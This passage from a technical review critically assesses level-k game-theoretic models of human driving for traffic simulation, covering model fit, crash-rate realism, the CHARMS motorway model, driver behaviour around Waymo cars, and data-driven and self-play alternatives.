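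The measure of fit is another reason for caution. In the thesis, Sarkar calculates the likelihood of each driver's shortfall in reward, not the probability of the manoeuvre. If a model halved every difference in reward without changing which manoeuvre is best, the shortfalls would halve, the estimated λ would double, and the log-likelihood of every observation would rise by ln 2 (about 0.69). The model's fit would improve even though its predictions stayed the same. This may partly explain why models with optimistic trajectory choices consistently had higher values of λ, since optimism may make the rewards of different manoeuvres more similar.

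Counting correct predictions avoids this problem. Sarkar did this for the simpler models, which consider one typical trajectory per manoeuvre:

| Study and measure | Best model of manoeuvres | Trajectories considered |
|---|---|---|
| **2020, fit (AIC)** | Noisy equilibrium | Typical and extreme |
| **2022, fit (AIC)** | Level 1, expecting others to follow the rules | Typical and extreme |
| **2022, correct predictions** | Level 0, following the rules | Typical only |

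The model of a rule-following driver predicted manoeuvres with an average accuracy of 78%, compared with 75% for the model of a level-1 driver, who expects others to follow the rules. Including reasoning about other people therefore didn't improve predictions of a single manoeuvre. Sarkar notes that many of the games involved little strategy, such as those in which a car was still approaching the intersection. A later chapter kept only encounters where drivers were more likely to be reasoning about each other, and pure rule-following did worse there than before.

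In both studies, λ also varied more between situations than between models. In the 2020 study, for example, it was much higher on average at red or amber lights, where drivers have few sensible options. For drivers who accelerated or braked hard, an optimistic level-0 model fitted better on average than the model that was best overall. Assigning a single level to all drivers at the intersection would hide these differences.

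### Is the driver thinking ahead or just careful?

A more basic difficulty is that a driver's choice depends on both beliefs and preferences, and the recording shows only the choice. Suppose that a driver wants to turn right as another car approaches with the right of way. The driver's reward is w · safety + (1 − w) · progress, where w measures how much the driver cares about safety:

| Outcome | Safety | Progress |
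|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 1 | 0 |
| **Turn, and the other car slows** | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Turn, and the other car keeps its speed** | −1 | 1 |

Waiting is worth w. An optimistic level-0 driver judges the turn by its best outcome, in which the other car slows, so the turn is worth:

0.5w + (1 − w) = 1 − 0.5w

This driver waits only if w is above 2/3. A level-1 driver realises that an optimist in the other car would keep going, so the turn is worth:

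−w + (1 − w) = 1 − 2w

The level-1 driver waits if its weight w is above 1/3. At an ordinary weight of 0.5, the level-1 driver waits and the level-0 driver turns. But a cautious level-0 driver with a weight of 0.8 also waits, and looks the same as the level-1 driver in overhead video.

If 60% of drivers wait, perhaps everyone has a weight of 0.5 and 60% of them are level 1, or perhaps everyone is level 0 and 60% of them have a weight above 2/3. More recordings of the same situation wouldn't show which is true, because 60% of drivers would wait in either case.

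Researchers usually avoid this problem by holding drivers' preferences fixed. In 2020, Sarkar and Czarnecki gave all drivers the same weights. Yaldiz and Yildiz concluded from their US-101 comparison that most drivers' reasoning was consistent with earlier studies. But when the policies for all levels share one reward, a driver who is simply more cautious than average will appear to reason at a different level.

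Sarkar measured how serious the problem is by letting the preferences vary. For each of 4,396 encounters at an intersection, a roundabout and a pedestrian crossing, Sarkar searched for any weights on safety and progress that would make the driver's choice optimal under each of three kinds of reasoning. These were a best response to what the other road users did, the optimistic rule and the pessimistic rule. The search found such weights in every encounter for all three, so with the weights free to vary, the recordings could not rule out any of these kinds of reasoning in even one encounter. Sarkar suggests that the approximate search used for the two level-0 rules may have made solutions easier to find, but the best-response result doesn't depend on that approximation.

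The estimated weights are also limited evidence of how drivers weigh safety against progress. Most were close to 0 or 1, which Sarkar interprets as a sign that drivers attend to one goal instead of balancing the two. But drivers who balanced both could produce the same result, because many weights can explain the same choice and the method reports the one that makes the chosen action look best. With two goals, that weight is at one end of the permitted range. In an example from the thesis, any safety weight above about 0.39 would explain why a driver waits, but the method would report 1.

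Restricting the preferences makes the comparison more informative. Sarkar tried a rule in which a driver looks only at safety until an action is safe enough, and then only at progress. The only thing that can vary is the threshold for "safe enough". This table shows how often some threshold could explain the driver's choice:

| Reasoning | Intersection | Roundabout | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Best response to the others' actual moves** | 68% | 97% | 100% |
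| **Optimistic level 0** | 72% | 57% | 67% |
| **Pessimistic level 0** | 72% | 57% | 64% |

If drivers think in terms of a threshold, those at the roundabout and the crossing seem to take other people's behaviour into account. Those at the intersection show no sign of this. However, the best-response driver in this comparison already knows what the others did, which no level-1 driver does. The result is therefore stronger evidence that drivers respond to other people in some way than that they reason at a particular level.

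### Level-0 drivers who change their minds

Fixed rules such as "always assume the best" are also implausible over several seconds. A driver who starts out patient may get tired of waiting, and even an unreflective driver will react as a gap closes. *Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior* (Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki, 2021) therefore models level-0 drivers with a simple automaton, a rule for switching between waiting and proceeding.

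In one version, an accommodating driver waits if some way of waiting is safe enough, and otherwise proceeds. In the other, a non-accommodating driver proceeds if some way of proceeding is safe enough, and otherwise waits. "Safe enough" again means above a personal threshold, which ranges from −1 for a reckless driver to 1 for a very careful one. Both drivers respond to the traffic without considering what anyone else wants.

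A level-1 driver watches a level-0 driver and narrows down the other driver's possible thresholds. Suppose an accommodating driver proceeds when the safest way of waiting has a safety value of 0.3. Waiting wasn't safe enough for this driver, so the driver's threshold must be above 0.3. The level-1 driver then chooses a best response to what the other driver might still do.

Sarkar and colleagues tested these models on 1,414 turns from the Waterloo intersection and 264 from inD, a set of drone recordings of German intersections. Each encounter lasted six seconds, with a decision every two. A model matched an encounter if some combination of thresholds for the two drivers led it to allow what the human driver did:

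| Model | Waterloo, left turns | Waterloo, right turns | Germany, left turns | Germany, right turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Level 0, accommodating** | 82% | 91% | 92% | 82% |
| **Level 0, non-accommodating** | 18% | 9% | 8% | 18% |
| **Level 0, optimistic** | 33% | 43% | 38% | 44% |
| **Level 1, responding to the automata** | 55% | 65% | 51% | 53% |
| **Equilibrium with a safety threshold** | 69% | 90% | 70% | 53% |
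| **Quantal level-k, λ = 0.5** | 34% | 43% | 38% | 44% |

The two automata together account for every recorded decision, which Sarkar and colleagues take as strong evidence that the automata describe level-0 driving well. They do describe it better than the optimistic rule does. But one automaton favours waiting and the other favours proceeding, and the researchers can choose both the automaton and the threshold after seeing what the driver did. They acknowledge that the level-0 model is partly descriptive instead of predictive because it doesn't specify when a driver switches from one automaton to the other. A fairer test would estimate a driver's automaton and threshold from the first two seconds and predict the driver's behaviour over the next four.

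The high score for accommodating drivers also doesn't show that most people are at level 0. Drivers turning across traffic generally have to give way, so they will usually wait whether they think carefully about the oncoming car or follow the law out of habit.

Another problem with comparing levels by their match rates is that the criterion for a match differed between models. The automata and the equilibrium model can allow several trajectories, and any of them counts as a match. The quantal model matched only if it gave the driver's actual choice a probability of at least 50%. If a driver was equally likely to choose any of three options, a quantal model with exactly the right probabilities would therefore never match.

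Among the models in which drivers reason about each other, the equilibrium with a safety threshold has the best or joint-best score in every column. Its drivers accept any action that is safe enough, even if a better one is available. Sarkar and colleagues nevertheless prefer the level-1 model, because the equilibrium fits only if drivers' safety standards are extremely low, with average thresholds between −0.94 and −0.84. They consider averages between −0.5 and 0.5 more reasonable.

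Their suspicion is reasonable, because a driver with almost no safety standards will accept nearly anything, which makes the model easy to match. But their decision depends on an untested assumption about preferences. The matching thresholds for the two automata average between 0.75 and 0.88, also well outside the range they consider reasonable. Applying the same standard to level 0 would have required them to reject the automata as well.

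Sarkar and colleagues also propose a "robust" planner for autonomous vehicles, for use when it is unclear which model of the other driver is right. The planner considers every combination of reasoning and threshold that fits the other driver's behaviour so far, and chooses the action with the best worst-case result. It is somewhat less safe in tight situations. In a simulated merge just before an intersection, it crashed in 5.3% of runs, compared with 0.7% for the equilibrium with a safety threshold. However, the simulated equilibrium drivers had access to each other's thresholds, which nobody knows on a real road.

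### Separating beliefs from preferences

The difference between a careful driver and a level-1 driver matters in a simulator because the two react differently to unfamiliar behaviour. In the example above, suppose that the approaching car is autonomous and drivers have learned that it always brakes for turning traffic. For a level-1 driver with a weight of 0.5, turning is now worth 0.75 and waiting 0.5, so the driver turns. The cautious level-0 driver still values waiting at 0.8 and turning at 0.6, and so still waits. A simulator with the wrong driver would wrongly predict how people take advantage of an autonomous car that always brakes, even if it reproduced past recordings perfectly. Rahmani and colleagues call the requirement to predict such reactions correctly "counterfactual validity under intervention", and list it among the needs of traffic simulation that earlier surveys did not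 fully address.

An experiment could use the same example. Participants in a driving simulator would face the same gap and right-of-way rule several times, but the experimenters would tell them different things about the approaching driver. People who turn only when they expect the other car to brake must be using a belief about the other driver. People who wait every time might be level-0 drivers or very cautious level-1 drivers, so the experimenters would need to repeat the test with larger gaps. To separate level 1 from level 2, they would also have to vary what participants think the other driver expects of them.

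Researchers could instead measure drivers' preferences when no other road users are around to reason about. How closely a person passes a parked car, or how fast they take an empty bend, partly reveals their attitude to risk. Holding that fixed, researchers could infer more about the person's beliefs from their behaviour at junctions. A drone over one intersection can't supply these data because it films each driver for only a few seconds, but instrumented cars that record the same people for weeks could.

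This approach assumes that a person's preferences stay the same across situations, which the thesis gives some reason to doubt. Sarkar compared drivers at different speeds and found significant differences in the estimated weights in 72% of comparisons and in safety thresholds in 42%. Thresholds may therefore be better for carrying preferences from one setting to another, but Sarkar compared different drivers, so the results don't show how much any one person changes.

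The choice of encounters also matters. If both drivers prefer the same outcome, such as one going first and the other waiting, a level-1 driver, a Stackelberg leader and an equilibrium player will usually all choose it. With safety thresholds, nearly all of the roundabout and crossing encounters in the thesis were of this kind. A few hundred encounters in which the models predict different choices could be decisive, while thousands more like those in the thesis would add little. Laboratory researchers can design games to produce such differences, as Costa-Gomes and Crawford did with their guessing games, but researchers who work with recorded traffic have to search for them, for instance at junctions where two drivers arrive together and neither clearly has priority.

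## Do level-k drivers produce realistic traffic?

Checking choices state by state can't show whether a model produces realistic traffic. A simulated driver who decides once a second and makes one fatal mistake in every 10,000 decisions would match recorded choices almost perfectly, yet crash about every three hours. Researchers have also compared level-k traffic with real traffic on crash rates, speeds and the distances between cars.

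### Two crashes per million miles

Albaba and Yildiz say that giving their simulated drivers a wider field of view brought crash rates down to realistic levels. They compare those rates with an American average, which they put at 2 crashes per million miles.

To measure the rates, they put one driver on the 600-metre ring among drivers one level below it. They tried eleven traffic sizes, from 75 to 125 cars, with 100 runs of 100 seconds for each. They plot the crash rates without converting them to distance, but the model's speeds allow an estimate. In 10,000 seconds, a car covers about 76 miles at the nominal speed of 12.29 metres per second and 153 miles at the top speed, which is twice that. One crash in that distance would be a rate of 6,500 to 13,000 per million miles.

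The plots for the drivers with continuous observations have a scale that ends at 1.5, presumably per cent, so these drivers crashed at most once in 100 runs at any traffic size. That is a good result for a simulated driver, but the test could not have measured a rate near 2 per million miles, because the result at each traffic size had to be either zero or thousands of times the national average.

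Pooling the results doesn't solve this. All three levels and all eleven traffic sizes together cover about 2,500 to 5,000 miles. Even if nobody had crashed, the true rate could still have been 600 to 1,200 per million miles, at 95% confidence. By the method that Kalra and Paddock used for deaths, a crash-free test would have to be this long to show a rate of 2 per million or less:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.000002) ≈ 1.5 million miles

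The evidence therefore supports only Albaba and Yildiz's weaker claim, that their drivers crash less than earlier level-k drivers did. They could have come much closer to testing the stronger claim by counting crashes among all the cars on the ring. Each run had about 100 cars, so this would have multiplied the mileage about a hundredfold. The crash count would also have been more useful, because the other cars drive among cars of their own level, where level-k drivers tend to crash more often.

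### One crash every 16 miles

On the slip road that Köprülü and Yıldız simulated, their safest result was the dynamic driver's crash rate of 1.2% among copies of itself. The main road is 305 metres long, or 0.19 miles, so the rate per mile is:

0.012 / 0.19 ≈ 0.063

That is about 63,000 crashes per million miles, or one every 16 miles, which is some 30,000 times the average that Albaba and Yildiz cite. The true figure is somewhat higher, because drivers who start on the slip road cover only 230 metres.

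Part of the gap comes from the location. A merging area concentrates conflicts in a short stretch of road, while most real miles involve no merging. If a real driver passed through an area like this once every ten miles, and every crash happened there, two crashes per million miles would mean one crash in 50,000 passes. The dynamic driver crashes once in 83 passes, about 600 times as often, even though these assumptions favour the model.

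The simulator accounts for some of the rest. Drivers make a decision every half second, and in that time a car at the average recorded speed of 9.78 metres per second travels almost its own length. Drivers also can't choose how hard to brake. "Hard decelerate" produces a random deceleration between 2 and 4.5 metres per second squared, usually below 3, while a real car on a dry road can brake at about 8. Merges that finish in a single half-second step make matters worse.

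The driver's own randomness also affects the crash rate. At 9.78 metres per second, a run takes 31 seconds and includes about 62 decisions, so a 1.2% crash rate is one crash per 5,200 decisions. A human who had 2 crashes per million miles at the same speed and decision rate would crash once per 165 million decisions. Under Boltzmann sampling at a temperature of 1, the probability of a bad action falls exponentially with how far its value lies below the best action's. If one disastrous action were available at every step, its value would have to be about 19 points below the best action's to match the human rate. A gap of 8.6 points would give one crash per 5,200 decisions.

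More training of the same kind would close this gap only slowly. Köprülü and Yıldız trained each driver for 6,000 episodes, or at most 1,100 miles, roughly what an American motorist drives in a month. Over that distance, a driver can't learn from experience to avoid a type of accident that happens once in half a million miles.

If the surrounding drivers crash every 16 miles, they will often hit the ego vehicle, and a tester will learn little about its own faults by counting its crashes. Such traffic may still help the tester compare two versions of the driving software, provided that both face the same drivers and the tester checks who caused each crash.

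Near misses are more practical to compare, because a few hours of recordings contain many of them. *Beyond RMSE* (2022) counts how often vehicles came inside each other's safety space on US-101 and I-80. None of the machine-learned models it tests matched the recorded totals. The same count would be easy to make for level-k traffic, since Li and colleagues already built a rectangular safety margin into their reward.

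### Eight driving styles, adjusted to German recordings

CHARMS, a three-lane motorway model by Wang and colleagues, is the most ambitious attempt at realistic level-k traffic. Its drivers differ in their goals as well as their expectations. Wang and colleagues first used ordinary level-k training, then adjusted the policies to fit recorded human driving.

A CHARMS driver sees the position and velocity of nearby cars and has five actions: keep speed, accelerate, slow down, change lane to the left, or change lane to the right. Training uses double deep Q-learning, which corrects the ordinary version's tendency to overestimate the value of actions by always taking the highest estimate. For example, if two actions are both worth 10 and the network's estimate of each is randomly one point too high or too low, the higher estimate averages 10.5. The double version picks the action with one network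 and takes its value from another, which is less likely to make the same error.

A level-1 driver earns a weighted sum of rewards for safety, speed and comfort. The safety term falls once a collision is less than three seconds away at current speeds, and the comfort term rewards repeating the previous action. For level-2 drivers, Wang and colleagues add the interests of others:

R₂ = E · (own safety, speed and comfort) + O · (benefit to the cars behind)

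The weights E and O depend on the driver's social value orientation, a psychological measure of how much a person cares about others' outcomes relative to their own. The four orientations are competitive, egoistic, prosocial and altruistic. Each has an efficient version, which favours speed, and a safe version, for a total of eight styles.

Next comes fine-tuning, or further training of a finished network on new data. The data are from highD, the drone recordings of German motorways. Wang and colleagues turned each recorded moment into probabilities over the five actions. If a driver accelerated twice as hard as average while moving sideways at the average rate, for example, the label is two-thirds "accelerate" and one-third "change lane". Fine-tuning then reduces the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the network's probabilities and these labels:

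KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) · ln[p(x) / q(x)]

It is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. A penalty for changing the network's weights preserves what each style learned in the first stage.

The program fills a road by drawing each car's orientation from a Poisson distribution and its preference for speed or safety from a binomial distribution, so two parameters determine the mix of cars.

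### What CHARMS achieves

Wang and colleagues first tested CHARMS as the ego vehicle, in its efficient and egoistic style, among 20 cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model. Each of the five models they compared drove for 1,800 runs of 20 seconds. They left out collision rates for the two rule-based models, whose rules are meant to prevent crashes. The last column converts the collision rate to distance, on the assumption that it is the share of runs with a crash:

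| Ego vehicle | Collision rate | Average speed (m/s) | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Intelligent Driver Model with MOBIL** | – | 23.67 | – |
| **Stackelberg game** | – | 23.73 | – |
| **Imitation learning** | 0.022 | 28.93 | 61,000 |
| **Earlier level-k model** | 0.023 | 32.19 | 57,000 |
| **CHARMS** | 0.004 | 29.38 | 11,000 |

CHARMS had about 7 crashes and the earlier level-k model about 41, a difference far too large to be chance. Speed probably explains some of the difference. Rule-based cars average just under 24 metres per second when they are the ego vehicle. If the surrounding cars drove at a similar speed, the earlier model was gaining on them about 50% faster than CHARMS was and had to pass more of them. But that can't easily explain a fivefold difference in crashes per mile. CHARMS is clearly the safer driver, though its crash rate is still thousands of times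 the American average.

It is less clear that CHARMS drives more smoothly. Wang and colleagues report that it accelerated harshly far less often than the other models, at a rate of 0.007. But when they compare the eight styles in the same environment, the efficient, egoistic style used in the first comparison has a rate of 0.186, which would have made CHARMS the worst of the five models there. Unless the two comparisons define harsh acceleration differently, one of the figures must be wrong.

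The driving styles are not very distinct. Average speeds range from 27.4 to 30.9 metres per second, and average gaps to the car ahead from 29.5 to 31.9 metres. Within each style, the gaps have a standard deviation of about 12 metres, so the distance a driver keeps is not enough to identify its style. Harsh acceleration varies more, from 0.061 for two of the safe styles to 0.205 for the efficient, competitive one.

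For the second test, Wang and colleagues used CHARMS for the surrounding traffic and let an Intelligent Driver Model car be the ego vehicle. They measured interaction density, the average number of vehicles within 30 metres in the same or a neighbouring lane, and how the ego vehicle coped:

| Surrounding drivers | Interaction density | Frequency of collisions less than 3 s away | Harsh acceleration by the ego vehicle |
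|---|---|---|---|
| **Intelligent Driver Model with MOBIL** | 2.001 | 0 | 0.076 |
| **Stackelberg game** | 2.070 | 0 | 0.086 |
| **Imitation learning** | 1.927 | 0 | 0.386 |
| **Earlier level-k model** | 2.022 | 0 | 0.267 |
| **CHARMS** | 2.167 | 0.012 | 0.154 |

Density is 8% higher than in rule-based traffic, a small increase equivalent to one more nearby car for about a sixth of the time. The measure also counts nearby cars whether or not they respond to the ego vehicle. Wang and colleagues treat worse performance by the ego vehicle as a sign of more complex traffic. By that standard, CHARMS ranks first for near-collisions but only third for harsh acceleration.

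Its near-collisions are the more interesting result, because no other traffic produced any. In one example, a car moving into the middle lane aborts its lane change because another car is crossing that lane on its way to the left. Drivers in Li and colleagues' simulator could not do this.

### Is it thinking further or being kinder?

Most level-2 drivers in CHARMS differ from level-1 drivers in their goals as well as their expectations, because their reward includes a term for the cars behind them. That term is the change in the following drivers' desired acceleration, calculated with the Intelligent Driver Model. It is nearly the same as the politeness term in MOBIL, which can be calculated without reasoning about what other drivers think.

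Wang and colleagues justify the difference by saying cognitive ability rises with each level, but considerate people don't necessarily think further ahead than selfish ones. A fair test of the extra reasoning step would compare a level-1 driver with an egoistic level-2 driver that has the same weights on safety, speed and comfort. Both would care only about themselves, so any difference between them before fine-tuning would come from the traffic they trained in.

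Fine-tuning makes the levels even less distinct because it moves each policy towards what German drivers did, whether or not that is the best response to level-1 traffic. The earlier level-k model in the comparison was not fine-tuned, so the drop from 41 crashes to 7 could come from the recordings, the reward or the training method. Testing CHARMS before and after fine-tuning would isolate at least one of these causes.

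CHARMS's mix of drivers also has less support than it seems to. Camerer and colleagues used the Poisson distribution for the number of steps people think ahead in laboratory games. Wang and colleagues use it instead for how much drivers care about others, and all the drivers they mix are at level 2. The laboratory results are therefore not evidence of how common altruistic drivers are. A Poisson distribution also has only one peak, so it can't describe a road with many competitive drivers, many altruistic ones and few in between. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that estimating the mixture of reasoning levels from recorded traffic could produce realistic variety. The same approach would suit the driving styles in CHARMS, because it would require estimating only two numbers.

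### Matching speeds and gaps

Wang and colleagues also compared their simulated traffic directly with the highD recordings, looking at the distributions of speed during car-following and of gaps to the car ahead during lane changes. They found that CHARMS had a significantly lower KL divergence from the recordings than the other four models on both measures.

This is the right kind of comparison for a traffic simulator, but CHARMS had an advantage. Its drivers had already trained on highD, and Wang and colleagues don't describe holding back any recordings for the test. The rule-based cars and the earlier level-k model hadn't trained on recordings at all. The result isn't circular, because fine-tuning matches single actions, while the test measures the speeds and gaps that follow from many actions. Still, it can't show whether CHARMS would resemble traffic on a motorway outside its training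 data. Albaba and Yildiz's I-80 test was fairer in that respect, because they hadn't used those recordings to build their policies.

A lower divergence in speed may also be easy to achieve. For two bell-shaped distributions with the same standard deviation, it is:

KL = (difference in means)² / (2 · standard deviation²)

If simulated cars drive 6 metres per second slower than real ones and speeds have a standard deviation of 4, the divergence is 36/32, or about 1.1. Raising the simulated drivers' desired speed by 6 would remove this divergence without making them any better at responding to other drivers. A proper baseline would be an Intelligent Driver Model also fitted to highD.

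Even a simulator that matched both distributions perfectly could pair speeds with the wrong gaps. Suppose half of real drivers travel at 20 metres per second with a 20-metre gap, and the other half at 40 metres per second with a 40-metre gap. A simulator that swapped the gaps would have the same distributions of speeds and gaps, but its fast drivers would be half a second behind the car ahead, while real ones keep a full second.

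The two distributions also don't show how often drivers change lane, since they only describe cars that are already following or changing lane. Wang and colleagues discarded many recorded moments of lane-keeping so that the network wouldn't learn only to keep its lane. If drivers change lane in 1% of real moments but in 20% of the balanced data, fine-tuning pushes the network towards changing lane far too often. Counting lane changes per mile would show whether the network does change lane too often.

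*Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Driver Interactions* (2026) applies stricter checks to another kind of game model, whose parameters are fitted to recorded drivers. It tests the model on 90 pairs of road users not used in the fitting, and measures the spread between vehicles as well as the average. When every driver in a group had the group's average parameters and the model did not know where each would end up, their mean speeds showed only 81% of the recorded spread. When parameters varied from driver to driver, the figure was 92%. The average parameters still gave better predictions of an individual vehicle's speed and acceleration, even though they make a simulated population too uniform.

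Köprülü and Yıldız had the data for a similar check. In the I-80 recordings, speeds in the two lanes they modelled had a standard deviation of 4.84 metres per second. In their simulation, they started most cars within 2 metres per second of the average recorded speed, which gives a standard deviation of only about 1.2. They didn't report whether the spread grew to a realistic size once the simulated drivers were controlling the cars.

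### When the other car drives itself

All these comparisons use recordings of traffic with only human drivers. In mixed traffic, the car of most interest is autonomous, and people may drive differently around it. It may put them in situations that rarely arise between human drivers, for instance by leaving unusually large gaps. They may also recognise the car and expect it to give way, which recordings without autonomous vehicles cannot show.

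The simulated drivers can't tell whether a car is autonomous. CHARMS drivers see other cars' positions and velocities, and the drivers in the motorway and slip-road models see gaps, relative speeds, lanes and similar quantities. They therefore respond the same way to an autonomous car and a human-driven one if both move alike. Level-k theory could represent people treating autonomous cars differently by giving drivers a separate belief about those cars, but someone has to find out what people believe.

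*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) used recordings from Waymo's own cars to compare 706 cases in which a human driver cut in ahead of a Waymo car with 3,172 in which one cut in ahead of another human. The median gap was 7.58 metres ahead of the Waymo cars and 9.57 metres ahead of the human-driven ones. The difference was almost as large when only cases at similar speeds were compared. The effect is modest, since in a random pair with one case of each kind, the gap ahead of the Waymo car would be shorter about 57% of the time.

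Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that drivers either exploit the autonomous car's caution or trust its brakes. They warn that simulators calibrated only on human traffic will underestimate how often and how severely people cut in. The evidence does not establish the claim about frequency, because the study compares the size of gaps, not how often drivers with the same opportunity cut in.

The shorter gaps may not be much more dangerous, either. Cars that cut in ahead of a Waymo were typically 6.9 kilometres per hour faster than it, while those that cut in ahead of a human driver were 3.8 faster. The gap ahead of the Waymo therefore grew more quickly, and at those speeds it would match the gap ahead of a human driver after about 2.3 seconds. Gaps under 5 metres were also rarer ahead of Waymos (9.1%) than ahead of human drivers (14.4%).

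Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that part of the difference might arise because the cars themselves keep a large distance. The lane changes they detected had a median duration of 0.6 seconds, barely above the minimum they allowed, so their method may have caught only part of each manoeuvre or mistaken some tracking errors for lane changes.

Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025), in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, studied 7,636 lane changes from the same dataset and found average durations of about 3.6 and 4.6 seconds for the more and less aggressive groups. They sorted drivers into cooperative and uncooperative by how they moved. Their counts give these shares of cooperative humans:

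| Human driver's role | Other car is human-driven | Other car is a Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| **Following a car that moves in ahead** | 25.5% | 32.5% |
| **Changing lane ahead of the other car** | 56.9% | 61.4% |

People were slightly more cooperative towards the Waymo cars in both roles. This is consistent with the shorter gaps, because a lane change counts as "cooperative" if it is slow and smooth, whatever space it leaves. But it doesn't fit the simple idea that people bully autonomous cars. The labels are also rough. Followers labelled cooperative slowed a lot, by 5 metres per second on average, and some may have been braking for a queue or a traffic light. Chung and colleagues present their work mainly as a method and caution against firm conclusions because the dataset has inaccuracies. The same caution applies equally to the study of gaps.

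Field experiments can control the situation better but are small. Chung and colleagues describe one in which 18 participants accepted smaller gaps around autonomous vehicles. In another, people followed an autonomous car differently only if they could see that it was autonomous. The second result is the most useful for level-k models because it suggests that drivers react to what they believe about the car as well as to how it moves.

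A change in average behaviour can also be misleading, because it can occur without anyone driving differently. Suppose that drivers keep 2 seconds behind cars and 3 seconds behind trucks. If the share of trucks among the vehicles they follow rises from 20% to 40%, the average gap grows from 2.2 to 2.4 seconds. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), a driving-simulator study, separates changes in traffic mix from changes in driving by comparing behaviour behind each type of vehicle. A level-k simulator can reproduce a change in which vehicles people follow, but it needs new policies if people follow them differently.

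People also react differently to different autonomous vehicles. In *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) used a driving simulator to compare an autonomous car that yielded, one that didn't and one that responded to the human driver. People drove significantly differently with each. A simulated driver that matches how people treat today's Waymo cars might therefore be wrong for another company's software, or for Waymo's next version if it drives more assertively.

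## How do level-k drivers compare with drivers learned from data or by self-play?

Instead of level-k drivers, simulations can use surrounding traffic that imitates recorded driving, learns by self-play, combines the two, or gets its driving style from a language model. Researchers have rarely given these approaches the same test, and none of the studies of the alternatives described below includes a level-k driver, so the comparison has to be indirect. The closest to a direct comparison is the CHARMS test, in which an earlier level-k model and an imitation-learning model crashed about equally often.

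### Traffic that imitates recordings

Many recent imitation models work like SMART. According to Rahmani and colleagues, their developers cut recorded motion into short pieces, build a vocabulary of these pieces, and train a network to predict each road user's next piece from the map and what has happened so far. To simulate traffic, the network samples a next piece for every car, moves the cars and repeats.

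Such models are usually scored with the method from *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023). A model receives about one second of a recorded scene and simulates the next eight seconds 32 times, for up to 128 road users. Its realism score depends on the likelihood those simulations gave the real outcome. For example, if a quarter of a car's simulated speeds fall in the same narrow band as its real speed, the model gave that speed a likelihood of 25%. The score covers speed, acceleration and turning, distances and collisions between road users, and position on the road. A model loses points for confident predictions that are wrong and for spreading its predictions too widely. The score is therefore stricter than the Kolmogorov-Smirnov comparison on the Los Angeles data, where vague predictions often passed. The final score is a weighted average between 0 and 1, in which collisions count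 for more than most features, according to *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026).

In January 2026, SMART-R1 had the highest score, 0.786, listed on Wizwand's benchmark results page *Motion Simulation on Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge 2025*. SMART-R1 is a version of SMART that *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) improved with reinforcement learning. The next three entries scored within about 0.001 of it. Waymo held no formal challenge in 2026, according to its *Challenges* page, but the leaderboards stayed open. Scores from different years aren't directly comparable because Waymo added a measure of red-light violations in 2025.

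*Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (Liang, 2025) compared seven entries on the 2024 metrics. None was a level-k model, but one, the widely used traffic simulator SUMO, used hand-written rules. SUMO has fewer than 100 adjustable parameters and scored 0.653, while a version of SMART with 8 million parameters scored 0.751. On interactions between road users, SUMO did slightly better than TrafficBots, one of the learned models.

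Liang also ran three of the simulators for 60 seconds instead of eight, to see whether small errors would build up:

| Simulator | Collision rate | Off-road rate |
|---|---|---|
| **SUMO** | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| **SMART** | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| **TrafficBots** | 25.1% | 15.3% |

Liang concludes that SUMO is more stable over long runs. That is clearly true compared with TrafficBots, but the comparison with SMART is mixed, because SMART left the road more often than SUMO but had slightly fewer collisions. In one SMART run, left-turning cars didn't give way to oncoming traffic and several of them crashed. Level-k reasoning is meant to handle this type of encounter.

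The realism score also covers only selected road users, mostly those that the recording tracked for long enough, as *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) points out. That paper adds counts of abnormal events among all moving road users. *RLFTSim* (2026) uses the realism score as a training reward. This is a reasonable way to improve a model, but it makes a high score weaker evidence about anything the score doesn't measure.

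The most important thing missing from recorded driving data is how traffic reacts when the ego vehicle does something new. Suppose recordings show that cars on the main road often slow down just as another car merges. They may have slowed to let it in, or it may have merged because they were already slowing. A model can predict the recordings well without learning which is true, but the difference matters once the ego vehicle forces its way in. Rahmani and colleagues warn that models trained on recordings may then fail to brake, or may yield when they shouldn't. A level-k driver always has a reason to brake to avoid a crash, because crashing lowers its reward, but how well it brakes depends on whether it met anything similar in training.

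### When everyone learns at once

In self-play, copies of one policy control all the cars, and the policy keeps changing as it learns from their experience. Level-k training freezes the other drivers first. The two methods therefore aim at different things:

level-k: πₖ is a best response to πₖ₋₁

self-play: π is a best response to π

A policy that meets the second condition is a Nash equilibrium, though self-play may never reach one. Self-play doesn't need a level-0 rule, but when there are several equilibria, it provides no way to choose among them.

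The merging game shows how this can go wrong. Each driver does better by yielding as long as the other pushes on more than about 23% of the time. If both start by choosing at random, both learn to yield more often. If the main-road driver's chance of pushing on drops below 23% first, the merging driver gains by pushing on, and the main-road driver learns to yield every time. If the merging driver's chance drops first, they learn the opposite convention. Both conventions have equally good payoffs, so luck early in training can decide which driver yields.

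In a two-player game like chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent, however that opponent learned to play. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) notes that most of self-play's successes have been in games of roughly this kind, and that driving is probably not such a game.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) reports such a foreign convention. The researchers trained drivers on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line. The cars never collided, but the main-road car gave way in 59% of the encounters. Hiding the stop lines from the drivers changed the outcome in only one encounter. The training reward included no term for stop lines, so the drivers had found some other way to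 settle who went first. An ego vehicle trained among these drivers could learn to pull out in front of main-road traffic, which would be dangerous among people.

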